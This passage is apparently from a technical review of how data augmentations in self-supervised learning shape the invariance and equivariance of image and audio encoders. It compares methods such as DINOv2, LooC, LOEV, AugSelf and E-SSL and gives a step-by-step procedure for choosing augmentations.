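On flowers, the Appearance model did no better than an untrained network (0.21). Its colour augmentations alone don't explain this, because the Default model had the same ones and still beat the Spatial model, which had none. The Spatial model probably did worse than the Default model because it relied on the colour shortcut and learned less about shape. The Appearance model may have had a shortcut of its own. Its two views always showed the same part of the photograph, so it could match them by the exact layout of light and dark. Removing a family of augmentations changes both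 what a network ignores and how easy the training task is.

Joining all three models gave the best average over the six tasks, at 0.71, only slightly above the 0.69 of three joined Default models. Most of that difference came from 300W. Using three models also triples the compute needed to encode each image. Joining can even lower the score, as on flowers, where Spatial and Appearance together scored 0.68, less than Spatial alone. For someone with a single task, choosing the right encoder takes less compute and is often about as good.

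Ericsson and Gouk also tested BYOL, Barlow Twins, DINO and SwAV, another self-supervised method. All four fell between the Spatial and Appearance models in both kinds of invariance. The researchers took this as proof that no encoder can be highly invariant in both ways. The result is weak evidence for that, because the four methods use much the same augmentations as the Default model.

### Invariance compared with data and architecture

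In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) measured how much the right invariances matter compared with other choices. They pasted photographs of everyday objects onto nature scenes and altered the objects in 18 ways, including rotation, hue shifts and blur. For each experiment, they trained one classifier on objects altered in the same three ways as in a later task, and another on objects altered in three other ways. They then froze both networks and trained a new linear layer on each for the later task.

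They repeated this with five architectures, 1,000 to 500,000 training images, and varying overlap between the training classes and the later ones. Having the right invariances usually made more difference than any of these. But on the real photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it mattered about as much as the architecture or the class overlap, and about as much as the amount of data or less. The real photographs are the better guide, because each class in the artificial images was a single photograph, so only the alterations and the background varied within a class.

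In another experiment, Speicher and colleagues trained networks on one to eight kinds of alteration and tested them on tasks with one to eight. Networks trained on every alteration in the task scored nearly 100%, however many others their training also included. Accuracy fell quickly if any of the task's alterations were missing from training. The extra invariances were harmless only because the task was to name the object, which none of the alterations changed.

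A third experiment shows how an invariance can do harm. A network was trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs with small objects pasted onto them at random. A probe on this network identified the pasted object only 15% of the time, where chance is 10%. When the network had trained on the same photographs without the objects, the probe was right 56% of the time. The first network learned to ignore the objects because they didn't help it classify the photographs. This training was supervised, so an encoder can lose information that is irrelevant to its labels, even if no augmentation alters that information.

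Retraining the whole network on the later task reduced the advantage of having the right invariances, and more labelled data reduced it further. The choice of augmentations therefore matters most when the encoder is frozen or labels are few.

### How invariance and equivariance can rise together

Augmentation can also raise invariance and equivariance together. Both rose when Lin and colleagues trained an image classifier with small rotations, shifts and rescalings. Invariance rose from about 0.28 to 0.41, but some of that gain may be chance. They report 0.34 elsewhere for what seems to be the same network without these augmentations, so separate runs may differ by almost half the gain. But deeper ResNets showed the same pattern, and so did the encoder of a segmentation network, where invariance rose from about 0.09 to 0.18.

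This is compatible with the trade-off that Ericsson and Gouk found between invariance to changes of position and invariance to changes of colour, because Lin and colleagues compared invariance and equivariance to the same changes of position. Lin and colleagues also measured feature maps rather than the final embedding, and their rotations went up to only 15 degrees, while Ericsson and Gouk's covered a full circle.

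Invariance and equivariance scores can both rise because a network's response to an alteration has a regular part and an erratic part. Suppose a small rotation shifts an embedding, and the shift has a regular part with squared length 0.20 and, at right angles to it, an erratic part with squared length 0.40. The total is 0.60, and a perfect rule could predict a third of it. If augmentation reduces the regular part to 0.15 and the erratic part to 0.10, the total falls to 0.25 and the predictable share rises to 60%, so the network is both more invariant and more equivariant. Further gains in invariance have to shrink the regular part, which a probe needs to read the angle, only once the erratic part is nearly gone.

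The training task also matters. Lin and colleagues trained one network both to classify images and to outline the objects in them. Its encoder had higher scores for both invariance (0.22) and equivariance (0.54) than encoders that learned either task alone. Outlining an object requires knowing where it is, so this objective discourages the network from discarding position, while a contrastive loss on whole-image embeddings has no term that does so.

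### Whether augmentations matter less with more data

Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) present the strongest challenge to all this in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained DINOv2 with four sets of augmentations on datasets of about 1 million to 142 million images. All four also hid some patches of the image. The table gives results for a large vision transformer trained on the largest dataset.

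| Setting | What differs between views of an image | ImageNet accuracy | Species accuracy (iNaturalist) | Segmentation (ADE20K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Crop, zoom, colours, blur and mirroring | 84.4% | 73.6% | 45.6 |
| Shared | Crop and zoom; every view gets the same colour changes | 84.0% | 73.6% | 44.8 |
| Crop + Resize | Crop and zoom | 83.5% | 71.1% | 44.4 |
| Crop | Crop only | 83.4% | 71.4% | 43.5 |

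On ImageNet, results with the full set of augmentations and with plain cropping differ by only one percentage point. In earlier work with smaller networks trained only on ImageNet, SimCLR lost 27.6 points and BYOL lost 13.1 when resized crops were the only augmentation.

The Shared setting is the most informative. It trains the network on many colourings of each photograph without training it to ignore colour, because the views being matched always have the same colouring. Original and Shared differed by 1.3 points after training on ImageNet and by 0.4 after training on the largest dataset. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations help mainly by enlarging the training set and only secondarily by producing invariance.

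The evidence for this is good for accuracy on ImageNet but less convincing for other purposes. Dropping the colour changes lowered the score on species by 2.5 points, and dropping the masked-prediction loss as well widened the gap between Original and Crop on this task from 2.2 points to 4.9. Masked prediction may therefore partly substitute for the augmentations used in other methods. "Scale" also has to mean more data, because enlarging the network widened the gap between the full set of augmentations and the better of the two crop settings, from 0.6 points for the small and base networks to 1.5 for the largest.

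The encoders had similar accuracy but differed in invariance. Moutakanni and colleagues made 16 augmented views of each of 100 images and measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of the same image's views. The average was 0.69 for Original, 0.64 for Shared, 0.58 for Crop + Resize and 0.56 for Crop. The order was the same after they adjusted for the similarity of unrelated images. With enough data, one can leave out colour jitter and still get a good general-purpose encoder, but it will respond to colour differently.

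On tasks not used to tune DINOv2, fewer augmentations often helped. Plain cropping raised accuracy on traffic signs from 80.3% to 85.1% and one chest X-ray score from 80.0 to 82.5, but it lowered accuracy on logos from 80.1% to 76.9%. Some of these gaps may be specific to one run, because the two crop settings differ only in zoom, yet their accuracy on traffic signs differed by 8.8 points.

Later work has mostly continued to choose augmentations by hand. *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes the matter as still disputed. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for JWST Galaxy Images and Low Resolution Spectra* (2026) trains DINOv2 on telescope images with augmentations designed around the ways observations of a galaxy can vary. That practitioners design augmentations by hand doesn't show that they need to.

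*Physics-Aligned Self-Supervised Learning for Scientific Imaging* (Kazimi and Sandfeld, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares the usual photographic augmentations with a set designed for electron microscopes, which leaves out mirroring and adds realistic noise and other instrument faults. With the microscope set, a fine-tuned DINOv2 classified microscope images with 76.7% accuracy instead of 66.7%. On a second task, estimating a crystal's orientation from its diffraction pattern, the average error fell from 9.9 to 5.6 degrees. The masked autoencoder's error was below 2 degrees with either set, as expected of a method that does not match views.

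Two details weaken the case. When Kazimi and Sandfeld trained a linear probe on frozen encoders, the designed augmentations changed classification accuracy by no more than 1.5 points for any of the five methods, and DINOv2 stayed at 43%. The designed set for diffraction patterns also still included quarter turns, which should change the crystal's apparent orientation just as mirroring does. The improvement may therefore come more from the added noise and distortions than from removing a harmful invariance.

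The two views must still differ. *Self-supervised Radio Representation Learning* (2025) used a frozen encoder to estimate the direction of a radio signal. The average error was 30.4 when both views were the unaltered signal, but 7.4 when training blanked out parts of the signal at random. Blanking is similar to cropping or masking a photograph, so this result is consistent with Moutakanni and colleagues' claim that a simple, general augmentation can be enough.

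### How strong an augmentation should be

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, propose a rule called InfoMin: two views should share the information that the task needs and as little else as possible. If x is the input, y its label, v₁ and v₂ the views, and I(A; B) the mutual information between A and B, the best views

minimise I(v₁; v₂) subject to I(v₁; y) = I(v₂; y) = I(x; y).

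If the augmentation is too weak, the views share irrelevant details, and the network learns those too. If it is too strong, the views no longer share everything the task needs.

In the coloured-shapes example, with two shapes and twelve hues, two unaltered views share log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits. If each view's hue shifts by −1, 0 or +1 hour, they share 2.4 bits. If each hue can shift by any amount, they share 1 bit, which is exactly what is needed to tell a circle from a square. Unrestricted shifts are therefore ideal for sorting shapes, but they leave the views with no shared information about colour, so they are useless for sorting by it.

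For real images, nobody can calculate the shared information exactly. Tian and colleagues estimated it as ln K minus the contrastive loss, where K is the number of candidates, including the match. This estimate is a lower bound and can be far too low. For the network that recorded shape and hue equally, the loss with unaltered hues was 4.23 with 256 candidates, so the estimate is 5.55 − 4.23 = 1.32 nats, or 1.9 bits, although the views share 4.6 bits. The estimate is useful only for comparing augmentations on the same network with the same settings.

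In their experiments, accuracy usually rose and then fell as the views shared less. In one experiment, the views were two 64-pixel-wide patches from the same photograph. Accuracy on two sets of object photographs peaked when the second patch was 128 pixels to the side of the first and 128 pixels below it. On ImageNet, cropping worked best when the minimum crop size was 20% of the image, and colour jitter worked best at a strength of 1.0 on their scale. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) found a similar peak. The ImageNet settings are best for recognising that dataset's objects, and there is no reason to expect the same peaks for other tasks.

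Leaving the needed information in both views is not always enough. Tian and colleagues made videos of handwritten digits moving across a photograph. When the two views shared only the digit, a linear probe misread 16.8% of digits. When they also shared the background and the digit's position, the network used the background as a shortcut, and the probe misread 88.8%, about as many as by guessing.

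They also tried learning the views, by training a network to recolour images so that their colour channels shared less information. Without labels, the network usually removed too much of the shared information. With a few thousand labels, it raised accuracy from 81.5% to 86.0% for ordinary red, green and blue channels, but only from 86.6% to 87.0% for channels that already separated brightness from colour. Choosing good channels by hand therefore worked almost as well as learning them. *Mutual Information Guided Visual Contrastive Learning* (Chen and Yang, 2025) instead uses mutual information to find extra positive pairs, by pairing video patches whose movements are related.

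### A procedure for choosing augmentations

Kazimi and Sandfeld recommend listing candidate augmentations, judging each by how the instrument forms its images, training briefly, and then adding or removing them one at a time. The procedure below adds the task's requirements, InfoMin, and the tests for invariance and equivariance.

1. **Write two lists.** One is for everything the task must ignore, and the other is for everything it must read from the embedding. If the encoder has to serve several tasks, anything that one of them must read goes on the second list.
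2. **Mark each candidate.** An augmentation that changes only things on the first list is safe to use. One that changes something on the second list should be weak or absent. If it changes something on neither list, it is worth including, since superfluous invariances did no harm in Speicher and colleagues' tests.
3. **Look for shortcuts.** Ask what a lazy network could use to match two views, such as overall colour, a constant background or the hum of one microphone. At least one augmentation should vary each of these. If a shortcut is also on the second list, as colour often is, use small changes.
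4. **Set the strength.** Train a small network at three or four strengths of each important augmentation, and plot the accuracy of a probe for the task. InfoMin predicts a peak, which may be at zero.
5. **Test both lists.** For each item on the first list, compare embeddings before and after the change and correct for the random-pair baseline. For each item on the second list, train a probe to read it, and run the parameter-prediction test if there is a transformation that alters it. If the embedding must also change by a rule, add the embedding-prediction test with its copy baseline.
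6. **Remove one augmentation at a time,** and repeat the tests. Use several random seeds. In Kazimi and Sandfeld's experiments, the masked autoencoder's accuracy with photographic augmentations had a standard deviation of 12.7 points across three seeds, so a single run could easily have reversed the result.
7. **Check the choice at a larger scale.** Small runs exaggerate how much accuracy depends on augmentation. The learning rate may also need to change. When Moutakanni and colleagues trained DINOv2 on ImageNet with only resized crops, accuracy was 49.6% with settings meant for larger datasets and 78.7% with settings meant for ImageNet. Changing the learning rate alone brought it to 74.2%.

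Here is how the first two steps might look for three tasks.

| | Flower species | Defects on metal parts | Musical key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must ignore | Viewpoint, distance, weather | Position of the part, lamp brightness, camera noise | Instrument, loudness, tempo, recording quality |
| Must read | Petal colour and shape | Fine scratches, stains | Absolute pitch, major or minor |
| Use freely | Crops, mirroring, brightness | Small shifts, brightness, realistic noise | Time stretching, noise, reverberation, volume |
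| Keep weak | Hue shifts, greyscaling | Crops, colour changes | Filtering |
| Leave out | Large hue shifts | Blur, random erasing | Pitch shifting |

**Flower species.** Dropping every colour augmentation is risky, even though petal colour is on the second list. The evidence is the results for the Default and Spatial models (0.83 and 0.74) and the 2.5-point loss on species in DINOv2. The Default model's colour changes were also fairly mild. They shifted hue by at most a tenth of the colour wheel in either direction and turned a fifth of views grey. Both views of a photograph were therefore in colour 64% of the time, and hue remained a useful clue.

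The Default set is a sensible starting point. The first changes to test are less greyscaling and smaller hue shifts, with brightness and contrast left alone. The probe should be tested on some species that differ only in colour, because average accuracy could hide a loss on them. If no augmentation strength works for both colour and shape, LooC and similar methods can keep colour in a separate part of the embedding.

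For detecting defects on metal parts, the most dangerous augmentation is cropping, which is usually the safest. Suppose a part has one tiny scratch at a random position, and each view is a square crop covering a fifth of the image. If the scratch is in one view, it is also in the other only 35% of the time, so training mostly teaches the network to ignore it. With crops covering four-fifths of the image, the second view also contains the scratch 92% of the time. Blur can erase a hairline scratch from both views, so any blur should be narrower than the finest scratch that matters.

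Mirroring is harmless for a plain sheet of metal, but it can hide the defect in a part whose hole is on the left instead of the right. Brightness changes should cover the range of the factory's own lamps, and the noise should match its camera. The most useful check is to add artificial scratches of known length to clean images. A probe should recover the length from the embeddings, and the embeddings should barely change when the lamps dim. Averaging over whole images can make a scratch look negligible, so the same test is worth running on patch vectors.

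**Musical key.** Transposing a recording changes its key, so pitch shifting must be left out of the training augmentations if the representation is to preserve key. In *Leave-One-EquiVariant*, Guinot, Quinton and Fazekas (2024) measured the effect of including it. They trained a contrastive music encoder with noise, filtering, reverberation and similar changes, then added pitch shifts of up to four semitones, time stretching of up to 30%, or both. The tagging score is the chance, in percent, that a recording with a given tag ranks above one without it. The key score gives partial credit for closely related keys.

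| Added augmentation | Tagging | Key | Tempo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7 | 57.4 | 70.4 |
| Pitch shifting | 90.1 | 16.7 | 72.1 |
| Time stretching | 90.3 | 64.7 | 36.0 |
| Both | 90.6 | 15.9 | 65.1 |

Each augmentation made performance much worse on the task that needed the information it changed, and slightly better on the others. Time stretching raised the key score by 7.3 points, so it belongs in the training set.

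With both augmentations, the tempo score was 65.1 (last row), far above the 36.0 with time stretching alone, so step 6 should include combinations. Guinot and colleagues suspect that the network can identify pitch shifts more easily than time stretches in three-second clips, but they have no firm explanation.

To test the finished encoder, one would stretch recordings and check that the corrected similarity is high, then shift their pitch by up to four semitones and try to predict the size of the shift from the encoder's output. Always guessing zero gives an error of 2.3 semitones, and an encoder for key should do far better. Even if the same encoder also has to tag recordings, pitch shifting should still be left out of training, because it would raise the tagging score by at most half a point and lower the key score by about 41 points.

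## Keeping information with separate heads or parameter prediction

Leaving pitch shifting out of training keeps a recording's key recoverable from its embedding, but loses any benefit of the augmentation. Some methods keep the augmentation and add an objective that trains the encoder to retain information about what the augmentation changes. One group uses several projection heads, each invariant to a different set of augmentations. Another trains a small network to predict the augmentation's parameter from the embeddings. Neither approach specifies how the embedding should change when the input changes.

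### One head for each augmentation

Xiao and colleagues introduced Leave-one-out Contrastive Learning (LooC). For n augmentations, LooC puts n + 1 heads on one encoder. Training makes the first head invariant to every augmentation and each of the other heads invariant to all but one.

This results from how the views are paired. Each training step creates one query view and n + 1 key views. The first key gets its own random values for all parameters. Each remaining key copies one parameter from the query and draws new random values for the rest. The following example uses two augmentations and a photograph of a car, where A, B and C are three random colour changes.

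| View | Rotation | Colour change | First head | Rotation head | Colour head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 90° | A | | | |
| Key 0 | 180° | B | Match | Negative | Negative |
| Key 1 | 90° | C | Not used | Match | Negative |
| Key 2 | 270° | A | Not used | Negative | Match |

The first head has the ordinary InfoNCE loss. The loss for head i is

−ln [ e^(q·kᵢ/τ) / (e^(q·k₀/τ) + … + e^(q·kₙ/τ) + S) ],

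where q and k₀ to kₙ are that head's outputs for the query and the keys, and S is the sum of the same exponentials over views of other images. The total loss is the average over heads. In the colour head, all three keys show the same car, so recognising the car cannot separate the match from the two negatives, but colour can. The encoder therefore has to pass colour on to that head.

Xiao and colleagues trained MoCo and LooC on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained one linear probe to predict which of four orientations a photograph had, and another to classify the object.

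| Training | Rotation (chance 25%) | Object |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo with random rotation | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| MoCo, both views rotated by the same angle | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| LooC with random rotation | 65.2% | 80.2% |

The third row is surprising, because training on two views with the same rotation doesn't push the network to discard rotation. It also does little to make the network encode rotation, though, since two views of an upside-down dog can be matched without using the dog's orientation. LooC's rotation head probably differs because its negatives include the same dog at other angles, which it can only tell apart by rotation.

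The extra keys require more forward passes but no additional backward pass, because MoCo encodes keys with a slowly updated copy of the network. Xiao and colleagues say the increase in computation is small, but if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, as is usually assumed, two extra keys make each step about 50% longer.

### How much of LooC's gain comes from the heads

Xiao and colleagues' headline result is an improvement of about ten points over MoCo on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal species. Most of this gain disappears in a fairer comparison, because the improved encoder had also trained with rotation and was a larger variant. In this variant, LooC++, every head has its own copy of the network's last block, and users keep the outputs of all the copies. Xiao and colleagues also trained MoCo with the same augmentations and, in MoCo++, added the same extra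 blocks. "All three" below means colour changes, rotation and texture randomisation, which repaints a photograph in the texture of another image.

| Encoder | Augmentations under study | ImageNet-100 | Species | Flowers, 10 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | Colour | 81.0% | 36.2% | 77.3% |
| LooC | Colour | 81.1% | 41.2% | 77.6% |
| LooC | Colour and rotation | 79.2% | 44.0% | 80.8% |
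| LooC++ | Colour and rotation | 81.2% | 46.1% | 78.8% |
| MoCo | All three | 77.9% | 39.5% | 81.1% |
| LooC | All three | 78.5% | 41.7% | 81.4% |
| MoCo++ | All three | 80.8% | 43.4% | 80.5% |
| LooC++ | All three | 82.2% | 45.9% | 81.9% |

With augmentations and network size matched, the separate objectives add 2.2 to 5.0 points on species and at most 1.4 on flowers. However, none of these tasks requires predicting the rotation itself, a task on which MoCo and LooC differed by 22 points.

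Keeping information can also make a classifier less robust. When Xiao and colleagues added LooC++'s texture head to its all-invariant head, accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 photographs rose from 78.5% to 80.3%, but accuracy on photographs with noise, blur and similar damage fell from 48.0% to 44.1%. They suggest that the classifier relied on texture as soon as it was available. Leaving some heads out may be better for tasks with damaged inputs.

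Xiao and colleagues tried a simpler pairing, leaving the query unaltered and applying one augmentation to each key. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 with colour changes fell to 74.9%, because most heads could then match views by their colour.

### Leave-One-EquiVariant for music

Guinot and colleagues adapted LooC to music in Leave-One-EquiVariant (LOEV), which has an all-invariant head, a head for pitch shifting and a head for time stretching. Their method needs no specially constructed views. It takes four three-second clips from each track, applies each of the two augmentations to each clip with 50% probability, and records only which ones it applied. The all-invariant head treats all clips from a track as matches. The pitch-shifting head treats two clips as a match only if neither is pitch-shifted, and the time-stretching head does the same for stretching.

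This is easy to add to an existing SimCLR pipeline, but it wastes data. At least two of a track's four clips must be unshifted to form a match in the pitch head, and 5 in 16 tracks have fewer. If the probability of shifting were 80%, 82% of tracks would have no match.

The table compares ordinary contrastive training with LOEV. The pitch score is a probe's accuracy at naming single notes, and the other scores are the ones used earlier for this encoder.

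| Added augmentation | Key, ordinary | Key, LOEV | Pitch, ordinary | Pitch, LOEV | Tempo, ordinary | Tempo, LOEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | | 85.4 | | 70.4 | |
| Pitch shifting | 16.7 | 38.9 | 74.8 | 84.0 | 72.1 | 71.3 |
| Time stretching | 64.7 | 60.0 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 36.0 | 71.2 |
| Both | 15.9 | 40.0 | 80.1 | 83.5 | 65.1 | 70.0 |

LOEV fully restores the tempo score lost by training with time stretching, but only a little over half of the key score lost by training with pitch shifting. Guinot and colleagues acknowledge that leaving pitch shifting out is still better for key. The best all-round encoder in the table is probably LOEV with time stretching alone. It scores higher than the encoder trained with neither augmentation on key, pitch, tempo and tagging (90.0 against 89.7 for tagging).

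Part of LOEV's loss on key may arise because shifted clips appear only as negatives in its pitch head. The network can therefore reject them by the artefacts that pitch shifting leaves in the sound, without registering the pitch. LooC avoids this because its query and match share the same alteration. But time stretching also leaves artefacts, and tempo recovered completely, so artefacts can't fully explain the loss. Guinot and colleagues point out that the pitch head also treats a barely noticeable shift exactly like a large one.

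A larger version, LOEV++, gives each head its own copy of part of the last block, which increases the network from 53 to 78 million parameters. With both augmentations, it scored 44.2 on key and 72.6 on tempo. The copies separate the information only partly. The copy that feeds the all-invariant head still scored 39.0 on key. If it were fully invariant, it should have scored no higher than 15.1, the score of a network of the same size with ordinary training.

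### Predicting the difference between two views

Parameter prediction needs no extra views. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, proposed AugSelf, which adds this term to the usual loss:

λ · Σ ℓ(φ(E(v₁), E(v₂)), ω₁ − ω₂).

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two views, ω₁ and ω₂ are their parameters for one augmentation, φ is a small three-layer network, ℓ is the prediction error and λ is a weight. The sum runs over the augmentations to be predicted, each with its own φ. This objective turns the parameter-prediction test into a training task, using two altered views instead of an original and an altered copy. The target is the difference between ω₁ and ω₂ because a single yellowish view may show sand or may have had its colours changed, whereas comparing two views of the same photograph shows how their colours differ.

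The training code has to record these numbers for each view:

- For a crop, it records the position of the centre, the height and the width, as fractions of the image.
- For colour jitter, it records the strength of the change in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- For blur, it records the width of the filter.
- For mirroring, it records whether the image was flipped, and φ predicts whether the two views agree.

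Image libraries often sample augmentation parameters internally, so Xu and Triesch (2023), in *CIPER*, wrote a wrapper to access them. AugSelf may not be able to use augmentations that have no obvious parameter, such as alterations made by a generative network.

The benefit of predicting augmentation parameters depends on the augmentation. Lee and colleagues trained small networks on STL-10 with each prediction task alone. A linear probe on flower species scored 54.4% after colour prediction and 38.2% after crop prediction, compared with 26.1% on an untrained network. It scored only 17.2% after blur prediction and 13.0% after predicting mirroring. They therefore used only crops and colour in the main experiments, where they added AugSelf to SimSiam, which matches two views without negatives.

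| Training on STL-10 | Objects (STL-10) | Food | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | 85.2% | 34.0% | 59.2% |
| With crop prediction | 86.0% | 35.7% | 62.1% |
| With colour prediction | 85.6% | 40.3% | 71.1% |
| With both | 85.7% | 41.6% | 72.2% |

AugSelf's gains are largest where colour matters, and they shrink with better pretraining. On a larger network trained on ImageNet-100, AugSelf raised accuracy on flowers from 88.1% to 90.7%. Across SimSiam and MoCo, it raised accuracy in 20 of 22 comparisons and lowered it slightly on cars and aircraft.

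The encoder also keeps related information that φ never had to predict. A linear probe identified which of the six possible orders the red, green and blue channels were in with 60.5% accuracy, compared with 24.7% for SimSiam alone and 16.7% for guessing. The error in locating birds in photographs fell by 27%.

AugSelf raised MoCo's accuracy on bird species by 4.8 points, while LooC, which used three views instead of two, raised it by at most 3.4. But the two gains start from different baselines, because Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the published MoCo score on birds. LooC's final accuracy was higher, at 40.1% compared with 37.0% for MoCo with AugSelf. Extra views can also improve training by themselves, and Lee, Kim and colleagues later compared several of these methods using equal numbers of views.

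For anyone who suspects that colour jitter is reducing accuracy, colour prediction is the easiest remedy to try first. It needs two views, four recorded numbers per view and a small network used only during training.

### Invariant or sensitive to the same transformation

*Equivariant Contrastive Learning* (Dangovski, Jing and colleagues, 2021) takes a different approach, called E-SSL, which keeps the usual augmentations for the contrastive loss and adds a transformation that the contrastive loss never uses. Each training step cuts a small crop from the image, makes four copies rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and trains a second head to classify the angle of each copy. The angles are generated within the step, so nothing about the other augmentations has to be recorded. The head can classify the angle from a single copy because most photographs have a natural way up.

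They used this to compare sensitivity and invariance to the same transformation. The figures are the accuracies of a linear probe on CIFAR-10.

| Treatment of rotation | SimCLR | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| Not used in training | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| Sensitive: the second head predicts it | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| Invariant: it is one of the augmentations | 86.3% | 86.1% |
| Half the embedding invariant, half sensitive | 91.3% | 91.1% |

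In smaller tests, sensitivity also worked better than invariance for turning images upside down, inverting their colours, blurring them and shuffling their quarters. Invariance worked better for left-right mirroring and greyscaling. Dangovski and colleagues suggest that sensitivity helps when a transformation disturbs the natural state of the data, as rotation does to upright photographs.

The comparison exaggerates the harm of invariance. About three quarters of the contrastive views were rotated in the invariant version and none in the sensitive version, while the test photographs were all upright. When Xiao and colleagues rotated views only half the time, MoCo lost just 1.6 points on ImageNet-100.

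In *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that predicting rotation helps a network classify objects because of an "explaining-away" effect. An object's class and its rotation are independent, but once the image is given, knowing one helps to determine the other. The shape 6, for example, may be an upright 6 or an upside-down 9, and knowing the digit settles the angle. Training a network to predict the angle therefore encourages it to learn features that identify the class.

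This would also explain a result on photonic crystals, materials with a repeating structure that controls light. Dangovski and colleagues predicted a property that stays the same when the repeating pattern shifts, so the network has no direct use for the pattern's position. Training the network to predict the shift still reduced the error of a model built on the frozen encoder from 1.24% to 1.17%, while training it to ignore the shift made no difference.

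Predicting rotation also partly replaces other augmentations. With random crops alone, SimCLR scored 76.0% on CIFAR-10 and E-SSL scored 83.5%. This is probably because rotating a photograph leaves its overall colours unchanged, so the model can't use colour as a shortcut to predict the angle.

On ImageNet, E-SSL raised SimCLR's accuracy with a ResNet-50 from 71.9% to 72.5% after 800 epochs. This result is now mainly of historical interest, since the DINOv2 encoders described earlier exceed 84% with larger networks and more data. Part of the gain also comes from extra computation, because the rotated crops added about 20% to the training time. SimCLR itself gained 2.4 points when its training doubled from 100 to 200 epochs, so 20% more training might have provided about half of E-SSL's one-point gain at 100 epochs.

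### Information without an orderly response

As in the parameter-prediction test, a low prediction error guarantees only that the embeddings contain information about the change. Even the scrambled encoder for coloured shapes could reach zero error, because a large enough φ can memorise which input produced each of the encoder's 24 embeddings and subtract one hue from the other.

E-SSL requires even less. Its second head only has to be able to separate the embeddings of the four rotations, which need not be related in any regular way. Dangovski and colleagues offer as evidence of equivariance that the average cosine similarity between rotated copies fell to about 0.3 during training. This shows that rotating the input changes the embedding, but not that the change is predictable. They state that E-SSL does not guarantee strict equivariance, and they prove only that a suitable encoder exists.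 Their proof constructs the map T′ as a lookup table, like the scrambled encoder's.

Xu and Triesch's method, CIPER, is slightly stricter because its predictor receives only the difference between the embeddings of an original and an altered copy. The augmentation parameter must therefore be predictable from that difference alone, whatever the original's embedding. The parts of the difference that don't encode the parameter can still vary unpredictably.

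A probe that reads colour or pitch from a frozen encoder only needs the embedding to contain that information. An application that has to calculate the embedding of an altered input also needs the embedding to change predictably with the alteration.

### Whether the two objectives compete

An encoder trained this way has to support an invariant output while also keeping the information that output ignores. It can do both because the projection head can discard what the encoder keeps. But the encoder has limited capacity, so information about crops and colour might crowd out information about objects.

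In the supplement to *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee and colleagues tested whether AugSelf's parameter prediction reduces invariance. They measured the cosine similarity between representations of original and augmented images for networks trained with and without AugSelf. The similarity barely changed with SimSiam (0.926 and 0.925), SimCLR or MoCo, and fell from 0.956 to 0.945 with BYOL. They conclude that deep networks have ample capacity for both invariance and parameter prediction.

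The measurement is a weak test of that conclusion because it uses the output of the projection head. It shows that the head can still remove information about the augmentations, but gives little evidence of what the encoder lost. The supplement's accuracy figures are more informative. As the weight λ rose from 0.5 to 2, accuracy on flowers increased from 70.9% to 72.4%, but accuracy on STL-10 itself fell from 86.1% to 84.6%, slightly below SimSiam without AugSelf. The objectives seem to compete, but only when prediction has a large weight.

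In *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning*, Jeon, Jang and colleagues (2025) later reran SimCLR with AugSelf added at an ordinary loss weight. Accuracy on the pretraining dataset rose from 83.4% to 84.0% for ImageNet-100 and from 85.2% to 86.0% for STL-10. Average accuracy on eleven other datasets rose by 0.8 points after pretraining on ImageNet-100 and by 3.4 points after pretraining on STL-10.

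Jeon and colleagues raise a different concern about capacity, that separate heads for invariance and equivariance learn much the same features. They added a third head whose output feeds both objectives, and average accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 69.7% for EquiMod, which has two separate heads. Users discard all the heads, so any benefit must come from a better-trained encoder.

Dangovski and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the last row of their table, that an embedding should be either invariant or sensitive to a transformation, not a mixture. Lack of room in the embedding probably doesn't explain that row, since accuracy with SimCLR stayed at 94.1% when they applied one of the two usual losses to only half of the embedding. Xu and Triesch dispute the conclusion. They trained CIPER on rendered objects seen from different angles, with a contrastive loss that matched views across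 angles and a second head that predicted the angles. A linear probe recovered the angle with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.13 for the contrastive loss alone, and object accuracy rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%.

The two results are compatible. Invariance to rotation harms the recognition of upright photographs, so adding it lowers accuracy, while invariance to viewpoint helps object recognition. A combination seems to work when the invariance itself is useful.

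### Different invariances at different depths

If the objectives interfere mainly near the output, placing them at different layers can help. Lee, Kim and colleagues report that accuracy improved when they moved AugSelf's prediction task from the final layer to an intermediate one. Zhang and Ma had earlier applied a related idea to the invariances themselves in *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning*.

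One method divides a ResNet into four stages and attaches a contrastive loss to each. The views for the first loss differ in crop and colour jitter. The second loss adds greyscaling, the third adds blur and the fourth adds mirroring. The early stages therefore learn only the most useful invariances, and an invariance of doubtful value can be confined to the last stage. Adding rotation to the augmentations for networks trained on ImageNet-100 showed the effect clearly.

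| Training | ImageNet-100 | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | 63.9% | 29.1% | 76.1% |
| SimSiam with rotation | 61.3% | 28.4% | 76.4% |
| Zhang and Ma's method, no rotation | 67.1% | 33.9% | 83.6% |
| With rotation in the last stage only | 66.2% | 34.1% | 84.7% |
| With rotation from the first stage on | 60.9% | 31.8% | 84.2% |

Training uses four pairs of views per image instead of one. If each pair passes only through the stages up to its own loss, and all stages require about the same computation, this takes 2.5 times the usual computation, plus some extra layers. The gain does not come from the extra losses alone, since using all the augmentations at every stage scored only 64.0%.

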